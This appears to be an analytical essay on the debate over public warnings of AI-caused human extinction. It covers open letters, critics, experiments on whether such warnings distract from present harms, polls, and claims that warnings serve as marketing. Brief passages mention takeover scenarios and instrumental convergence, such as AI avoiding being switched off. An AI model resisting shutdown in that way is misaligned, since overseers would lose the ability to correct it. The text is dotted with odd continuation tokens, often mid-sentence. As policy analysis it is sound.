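The dispute became much more public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the companies didn't act quickly. The letter received 31,810 signatures, including Bengio's, which Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Eight years earlier, Ng had counted him among the sceptics.

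In May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept it short so that experts who disagreed about the details could still sign. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, some of the industry leaders had previously voiced their concerns only in private.

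Critics quickly objected to the warnings. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against "sci-fi dressed up as science" and wanted people to focus on harms AI was already causing. In June, a *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, described warnings of extinction as "fearmongering narratives". The editors also thought such talk encouraged nations to race one another and let executives and technologists dominate the debate.

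Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that *Nature* lacked expertise comparable to that of the scientists it was dismissing. Even the economist Tyler Cowen, who made fun of "AGI Doomster Twitter", complained in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) that the editorial had brushed the risk aside "without engagement". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, observed that the calls for silence came overwhelmingly from one side, and that people worried about extinction rarely asked those who study bias or misinformation to keep quiet. Häggström mostly sympathizes with AI safety, but the editorial's title certainly fits this pattern.

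In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they wanted to engage with critics who said their company's work would destroy the world, but that there was "no standard argument to respond to". Goertzel had made much the same complaint in 2010. It was fairer then. By 2025 critics could point to several long arguments, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, though these don't all rely on the same premises.

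### How warnings could backfire

Goertzel mainly feared that people would stop developing something enormously useful. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of the about 60 million deaths that occur each year. A year's delay would then lose 60 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. So his argument works only if the risk is very small or the delay would barely reduce it. The second is plausible, because a frightened government could easily pass rules that slow research without making it safer. For example, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues worry in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that limits on the open release of models would make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

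Dafoe and Russell reply that studying a danger isn't the same as opposing a technology. Nuclear engineers who analyse meltdowns aren't forgetting about cheap electricity. The warnings don't seem to have frightened off investors, since AI companies' spending rose enormously after the 2023 letters. *Nature*'s editors worried that doomsday talk attracts investment instead.

Another objection is that dramatic warnings make safety research look unserious to other scientists, whose help it needs. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) regretted that many people laughed off discussion of AI risk. There were still signs of this in reactions to a survey AI Impacts published in 2024, in which half of the 2,778 researchers put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at 5 percent or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich,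 a former president of the association whose fellows Etzioni had surveyed, said he declined to take part because many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it, partly because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

Van Erven's complaint seems fair, but it is a reason for clearer warnings, not for silence. Silence may be part of what makes the subject embarrassing. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reacted, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. If researchers are similarly taking their cue from one another's calm, each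 one who speaks up makes it easier for others to do so. The Center for AI Safety hoped for this effect, and introduced its statement by noting how hard it can be to voice such concerns.

Warnings can also lose credibility when a predicted date passes. This could easily happen to *AI 2027*, because its title names a year and its forecasters later found that progress was slower than in their scenario. By 2028, people who remember only the title may think the whole idea was wrong. Even a careful forecast can have this problem. If a forecaster gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, then two times out of three it won't arrive, and the forecaster will look wrong to anyone who heard only the alarming part.

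Bostrom avoided this by saying that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being near. Price and Connelly add that false alarms are sometimes worth accepting. Emergency rooms test many people with mild chest pain who turn out to be healthy, to avoid sending home the few who are having heart attacks. But the public might well stop listening after false alarms, whereas patients still come to hospital even if last year's test was clear. Grace (2021) collected messages from people who were ignoring fire alarms, including one who expected to sit through a real fire because the alarm in their building went off so often.

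Sceptics have also risked their credibility. In 2015 Ng thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, if at all. Häggström notes that as late as 2021 experts usually expected transformative AI to be decades away, but by 2024 forecasts often put it less than ten years away.

Some researchers also worry that publicity will make a technical question partisan. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point to climate change and Covid-19, where political division weakened the response. When people sort themselves into two opposing groups, they stereotype one another more easily, and fewer hold views that cut across the divide. Bristow and colleagues saw this starting to happen between researchers who study present harms and those who study future ones, even though both groups support many of the same policies.

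In the United States the subject hadn't become clearly partisan by then. MIRI's *The Problem* notes that senators convened a bipartisan forum on "doomsday scenarios". AI also affects jobs, schools and elections, so it was likely to become political whether or not anyone mentioned extinction. Campaigners can still reduce the damage from partisanship by working with people whose support would surprise the audience. Bristow and colleagues recommend this as a way for groups to understand each other.

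The last fear is that people who believe a warning will despair or turn violent. The evidence for despair is thin. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the *Nature* editorial reports explaining the danger to strangers, and says most were convinced and "look disheartened". Richards and colleagues bring up violence to test what people really believe. If the danger is plausible, they ask, why not bomb data centres and outlaw the chips? They suspect most AI researchers reject such measures because, at some level, the researchers think extinction is very unlikely.

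Somebody could think the risk was one in ten and still oppose bombing a data centre, because it is wrong and would kill people, discredit the cause and leave every other data centre running. The accusation that Goertzel was committing a Holocaust is more worrying, since it treats a researcher as a mass murderer. Warnings are probably less likely to cause despair or hatred if they offer people something lawful and useful to do. The pause letter did this to some extent by proposing audits, liability and public funding, and by promising a flourishing future.

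### Reasons to warn anyway

The strongest moral argument for public warnings is consent. If a few companies are taking a risk with everyone's lives, everyone has a claim to know about it and to have a say. The pause letter's signatories objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatures, goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Private advice to officials can't provide public consent, even if it works well otherwise. But consent also requires people to know how uncertain the experts are, so a warning that exaggerates the danger to get support leaves the public no better able to decide than silence would.

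Warnings can also bring people into the field, since students can't choose to work on a problem they have never heard of. Bristow and colleagues report that critics complain about how effectively AI safety groups recruit college students, because they think it takes talent away from more urgent problems. These critics seem to accept that the recruiting works.

Public concern may also make costly measures politically possible. A minister who proposed delaying a profitable technology would need voters who understood why. *Statement on AI Extinction* was intended to bring the risk further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas politicians can discuss without seeming extreme.

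Finally, institutions are slow. Price and Connelly compare AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA at least had people responsible for the decision and a procedure for hearing the engineers. Nobody had set up anything comparable for advanced AI, so Price and Connelly thought journals such as *Nature* had to take more care in the meantime. But the *Challenger* engineers were specialists warning other specialists, so the example supports building institutions more directly than it supports warning the public.

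### How early to warn

In a 2020 article, Etzioni made a good case for waiting. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reprints the article and answers it. Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would show human-level AI was approaching, such as AI that could frame its own learning problems, drive as well as a person, do most of a doctor's job, or hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He thought that once one of these happened, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

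The response objects that these achievements would mean human-level AI was already close, and preparing for it could take many years. Waiting for them would be like a government refusing to fund pandemic preparation until an outbreak had begun.

Yudkowsky doubted that people would recognise the signs that human-level AI was near. He noted that Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away two years before he helped to achieve it, and that Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible three years before he produced one. At a conference, a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that human-level AI was far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

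Etzioni's conversation canary has since provided a test of both views. By 2023 chatbots could discuss almost any subject at length. Researchers still disagreed about whether this meant anything, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but concern did spread. Grace had argued that societies rarely get one undeniable signal of danger. In her account, evidence and discussion build up while a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and others join when they choose. The letters of 2023 fit that description well, although nobody knows whether the process is fast enough.

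The table shows what early and late warnings could achieve in each kind of takeoff. "Early" means before human-level AI exists, and "late" means after strong evidence of danger appears.

| | Early warning | Late warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff (months)** | May be the only warning that leaves time to pass laws, but the evidence is weak and many people won't believe it | More people believe it, but takeoff may end before governments can act |
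| **Slow takeoff (years or decades)** | Gives researchers and governments a head start, but people may stop listening if years pass without a disaster | Has better evidence behind it and still leaves time to act |

The two serious mistakes are to warn late in a fast takeoff and to warn early in a slow one. Suppose the first mistake would do nine times as much harm as the second. Warning early is then better if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 10 percent. If people would heed an early warning only a third of the time, it would prevent only a third of the harm from the first mistake, and the threshold rises to 25 percent. If the two mistakes are equally harmful and people would always heed the warning, the threshold is 50 percent. Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff, by his economic test, at about one in three, so warning early would be better in the first two cases but not in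 the third.

A person can think that a fast takeoff is unlikely and still want to warn the public early, provided that losing trust over a false alarm would do fairly little harm. But it might be very harmful, because a slow takeoff could also end in catastrophe, and a public that had heard twenty years of false alarms might ignore a correct warning. On the other hand, AI would keep becoming more powerful during those years, so people might not feel foolish for having worried.

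The hardest case is a fast takeoff that is still decades away. Early warnings would wear down public trust for years before it began, and there would be no time for a warning afterward. Warning people about particular events instead of dates would help. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a method for experts to identify early warning signs in advance. Governments could then commit to specific steps if a sign appeared, and the people who gave the warning would not lose credibility if that took thirty years. But someone outside the AI companies has to see the sign in time. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's early warning threshold came out almost four months after the date it covered. In a takeoff lasting 18 months, that delay would take up more than a fifth of the time.

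## Do extinction warnings persuade people, or distract them from present harms?

Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity seem to make people somewhat more worried about that risk, and the best experiments found no consistent sign that these warnings make people less worried about the harms AI is already causing. There is much less evidence that the extra worry leads people to do anything.

*Nature*'s editors and many other critics argued in 2023 that doomsday talk draws attention away from problems such as biased software and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the "distraction hypothesis" and test it in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people.

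### What headlines do to readers

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each time, Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI causing a catastrophe. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

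Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings. The p-values account for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

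| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
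| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The effect was modest, a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the warning consisted of only five headlines. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

One result does support the critics. In May, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't reappear in the larger June experiment. Judging by their unadjusted p-values, the June results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point ratings of present harms, so any distraction from the headlines was small.

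The experiments measured opinions just after people had read the headlines, so they can't show what years of alarming news would do. The participants were also paid volunteers from a survey website. A bigger limitation is that they could rate every danger as serious without having to choose between them, whereas newspaper editors, foundations and legislatures have to divide limited space, money and time.

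### Newspapers, funders and legislators

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that putting hypothetical dangers first shifts money and lawmakers' attention away from existing harms. Most of the evidence from that year doesn't show this happening. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced at the end of October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy in the months after the extinction statement.

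The British government's AI Safety Summit in November better fits the warning that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms.

Funding for work on present harms seems to have grown. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as the $570,000 over five years it gave in 2021. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations were mostly at least as common after the spring of 2023 as before.

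This evidence rules out a sudden collapse in support, but not a smaller loss. ChatGPT had made everything about AI more popular, so the money and attention might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The effect on newspaper coverage is the least certain, because search figures don't show which stories editors dropped to make room for ones about extinction.

### The case for talking about jobs and children

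Some people who take extinction seriously still think campaigners should talk to the public about harms that affect people's own lives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that this would work better than prominent warnings of extinction, which have failed to produce a mass movement in three years.

Their best evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The test was meant to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. It used three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

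Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

This is good evidence that extinction is a less appealing theme than jobs, but one theme would rank last even if all 18 messages persuaded people. The test had no comparison group that saw none of the messages, so it can't show whether the extinction messages had a small effect, no effect or a bad one. The wording of individual messages also mattered a great deal. One about a chatbot that had seemed like a good therapist did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme.

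The participants also only said what would move them to act, and didn't have to act. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular theme may therefore not be the one that leads the most people to contact a politician.

Their other data come from a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships, but people ranked AI itself below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

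To explain why extinction does badly, Trippenbach and colleagues turn to psychology:

- **Thoughts of death.** People become defensive when something reminds them that they will die, so they may dismiss a message that says everyone will.
- **Exponential growth.** People tend to underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up, so a scenario like *AI 2027* may feel unrealistic.
- **Personal relevance.** People remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

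All three come from research on other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI warnings.

The first explanation fits their own examples poorly. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low after a peak in May 2023, but searches about AI and suicide rose sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they count among the films that successfully influenced the public, was also about death. They say viewers could relate to it because many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This supports the point about personal relevance, but it suggests that people don't always turn away from death. Hoes and Gilardi's readers also didn't become less worried about catastrophe after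 reading about it.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could later help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that politicians might stop at parental controls for chatbots. Rules for products that children use would do little about unreleased models that speed up research inside AI companies, and if takeoff took only months, there might be no time to extend the rules to those models.

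### Experts who read a warning

Researchers might respond to arguments that leave the general public cold. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics, and gave each of them one of four texts at random:

- an essay by Stuart Russell about the difficulty of making AI do what people want
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about several new technologies
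- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention extinction and served as a baseline

Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to be statistically convincing. The experts found Russell's text the most plausible. Some objected to arguments that extrapolated from past trends, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

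Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 for each text. An effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi measured would be very hard to detect in groups of that size. Only about 10 percent of the people invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety. The result is therefore better evidence that a five-minute reading doesn't have a large effect on experts' views than that it has no effect.

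Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the research. For example, 63 percent of the experts knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to think people exaggerate the risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Even so, 77 percent of them agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of the experts didn't need much persuading.

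### Does fear lead to action?

People can fear extinction from AI without making it a priority. The clearest evidence is a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In that poll, 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

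A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. That leaves only about 2 percent who thought extinction was likely and ranked AI that high. So about 7 percent of voters who thought extinction was likely made AI a top-two issue, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. The figures are rounded, but this belief seems to have made almost no difference to how voters ranked AI.

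Saying that voters don't care is still too strong, because they may expect extinction to be far off, doubt that any politician can prevent it, or worry more about paying the rent. Some may also have agreed with an alarming statement without thinking about it much. A warning about timing might help with voters who expect extinction to be far off, and a specific proposal might help with those who doubt that politicians can prevent it, but repeating that AI is dangerous would probably do little for either group.

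Most of the research doesn't measure whether people act on the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about a petition for responsible AI development, but the results they discuss in their article are about beliefs. A better test would be to send different warnings to randomly chosen groups and count how many people in each group later donated, joined a campaign or wrote to a legislator.

### Where opinion stands

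By the autumn of 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Concern about human control and concern about workers evidently go together, whatever caused them.

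Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In day-to-day life, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 percent expected the opposite, much the same as in March.

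The gap between 73 percent in this poll and 27 percent in Jain's probably comes mostly from wording. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned, while Jain's poll asked whether they thought extinction was likely. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could reasonably say they were very concerned, because the outcome would be so terrible. Campaigners who quote the 73 percent as the share of people who expect a catastrophe are misreading it.

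### Why polls can't show that warnings worked

Comparing polls from before and after a famous warning can be misleading. On 3 April 2023, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 percent were "very" or "somewhat" concerned. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question in November, the total was 43 percent. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36 percent for a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024.

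Concern therefore seems to have fallen after the best-known warnings, but this doesn't prove they backfired. People had spent another year and a half using chatbots without a disaster, and concern might have fallen further if nobody had warned them.

The later rise is no easier to explain. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If warnings caused the rise, they persuaded liberals but not conservatives. Liberals may instead have been reacting to President Trump, who opposed slowing AI down. Either way, the fear that extinction would become a partisan subject seems more justified than it did in 2023.

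People are less divided over the pace of AI. In a poll from around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Most adults already held this view before the prominent warnings of September 2026, so the warnings didn't create the majority. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent of adults held it in February, almost the same as the 64 percent in the autumn poll. The two surveys offered different answer choices, so opinion may have changed despite the similar figures.

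AI also got better between these polls, more people used it, and fears about jobs and data centres grew. Public opinion can also influence the people giving the warnings, since company leaders may speak more freely about danger when voters are already worried. According to the research website Our World in Data, few pollsters have asked the same questions about AI for long enough to show a trend.

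Pollsters could get closer to an answer by asking the same question every day and comparing people interviewed just before an unexpected warning with those interviewed just after. If they asked the same people again six months later, they could also see whether the worry had lasted.

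## Do warnings advertise AI and speed the race?

The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic say they started their companies partly out of fear of what others might build. There is much less evidence that talk of extinction helps such companies raise money. Critics often treat these as one claim, but a warning could frighten an engineer into starting an AI company without impressing investors.

### The apocalypse as a sales pitch

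The claim that warnings are advertising returned in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Coxon said this was "not a marketing stunt".

Serazio (2026) replied in Fortune's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product. In Serazio's account, AI companies want enormous sums from investors, so they need to sell something enormously powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls this "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour doesn't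 doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. The idea predates 2026, and Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes an earlier slogan, "The paranoia is the marketing."

In the Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball goes further and blames the AI industry for imposing the extinction story on everyone else. Companies may have used the story, but they didn't invent it. The Singularity Institute was warning of extinction from AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Ball mentions warnings by Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI.

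Warnings work as a sales pitch for AI only if investors respond to them, the people who warn gain from it, and the warnings bring in money that wouldn't have come anyway.

### What investors say

Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked several people in finance about this. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that whether a company might end civilisation didn't really come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors cared mostly about revenue, but he thought the danger might help, because if AI is that powerful, companies and governments have to buy it to defend themselves. He added that a company about to sell shares wants this kind of attention.

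The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions varied widely. Some investors feared that the talk would backfire and lead the White House to take a stake in the companies, leaving other shareholders with less.

Singh's argument is the most plausible version of the claim because it explains how danger leads to sales. But it works much better for some dangers than others. A bank that fears AI hackers can buy AI to find its own weak points, but it can't buy protection from human extinction. The claim also rests on the impressions of a few people, and nobody seems to have measured whether investors pay more after a warning.

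Critics often cite timing as evidence that warnings serve as advertising. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, and calls the essay a "pitch deck". Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes similar timing in June, when Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development days after filing confidentially to go public. Timing is weak evidence, because investors usually take longer than 17 days to agree on $30 billion, so many had probably decided before the essay appeared. Anthropic also talks about danger so often that almost any funding round would come soon after a warning.

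Anthropic's share sale gives a slightly better test. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, Anthropic told potential shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The section on risks had about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In November, investors bought $81.3 billion of shares, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

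So the warning didn't scare investors away, but that doesn't mean it attracted them. Securities law requires companies to tell buyers what could go wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company. If warnings of extinction helped sell shares, Anthropic would have had reason to emphasize them in its prospectus.

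Anthropic used safety as a selling point. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a letter in which the founders present it as a company that would help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Some investors may well prefer a developer that seems responsible, and the danger has to sound real for that to matter. But they could prefer it because it seems less likely to face lawsuits, rather than because the risk of extinction makes AI more exciting to them.

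Companies' paid advertising doesn't rely on fear either. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency.

### Who gains from the warnings, and from the rules?

The people giving warnings don't all have the same interests. An employee who owns shares gains if a warning raises the company's value, but Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Warnings can also hurt companies. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation.

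Anthropic had some reason to expect trouble. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology because it wouldn't allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were still in court when the company filed its prospectus. The dispute was about limits on the use of AI, not predictions of extinction, but a company interested only in sales would probably have avoided it.

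Some critics think the companies expect to gain from regulation instead, through "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry. Bode argues in *Selling You The End Of The World* that AI companies want rules that make life harder for smaller and foreign competitors. This is possible, because compliance often costs about the same whatever a company's size. A $5 million safety audit would take 25% of the annual income of a company that earns $20 million a year, but 0.05% of the income of one that earns $10 billion.

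The advantage mostly disappears if the rules exempt small developers. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although the theory predicts they would welcome it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought it did too little about smaller models. This is one bill, and companies may support other rules for selfish reasons, but their opposition is evidence against the idea that large firms generally want laws about extinction.

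Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. He describes extreme danger but proposes timid measures, which makes it easy to dismiss him as "just another tech CEO crying wolf" to shape regulation in his own favour. His caution could mean that he doesn't quite believe the warning or that he thinks stronger laws have no chance of passing, and we can't tell which from his proposals alone.

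### Would the money have come anyway?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the critics' argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: more hype and investment, more power for technology executives, a public debate about future risks, and laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from the harms AI does today.

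For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. The table gives their answers.

| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence that it does | Not necessarily, as money could go to both problems |
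| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. Academics, politicians and campaigners speak too | Probably not. They already had money and power | It could |
| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence. Google publicly apologised for biased images | Probably not. OpenAI staff accused it of restricting what they could tell regulators about safety | Somewhat, if companies play down present harms |
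| Politicians write laws about future AI | Mostly not. California passed laws on deepfakes | Newsom's veto suggests not | In principle |

On investment, Swoboda and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the funding and the alarm. People saw what the chatbot could do, investors wanted a share of the profits, and the faster development that followed worried more researchers. Warnings and investment would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

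The order of events supports this. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter and four months before the extinction statement. Investors also have a more ordinary reason to keep paying. Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, describes sales of coding tools to businesses as the industry's most promising source of income. The same article reports that investors increasingly fear they won't get their money back soon, which suggests that a frightening story isn't enough for them.

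Some of the reasoning in the analysis is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives played down risks instead of exaggerating them. But being dangerous doesn't make a cigarette more useful, whereas a model that can break into a computer network is probably also good at securing one. AI companies therefore have a reason to mention danger that tobacco companies never had. The lack of evidence that warnings raise investment also doesn't show that they have no effect.

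The explanation also leaves out what led to ChatGPT. Warnings about AI were one of the reasons OpenAI was founded, and OpenAI went on to make ChatGPT, which may have caused the boom of 2023.

### Companies founded out of fear

In a blog post in February 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk to suggest a new AI project. He thought that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading company trying to build human-level AI.

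Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. They wrote that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it wrongly. When it came within reach, they said, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Altman's email is better evidence of the motive, since he didn't write it for the public.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and give a similar reason for doing so. Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave calls the company's position a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company would rather have developers who care about safety in the lead than leave it to others. Seymour's article in Jacobin aptly describes this as reasoning in which the risk becomes the justification for building the technology.

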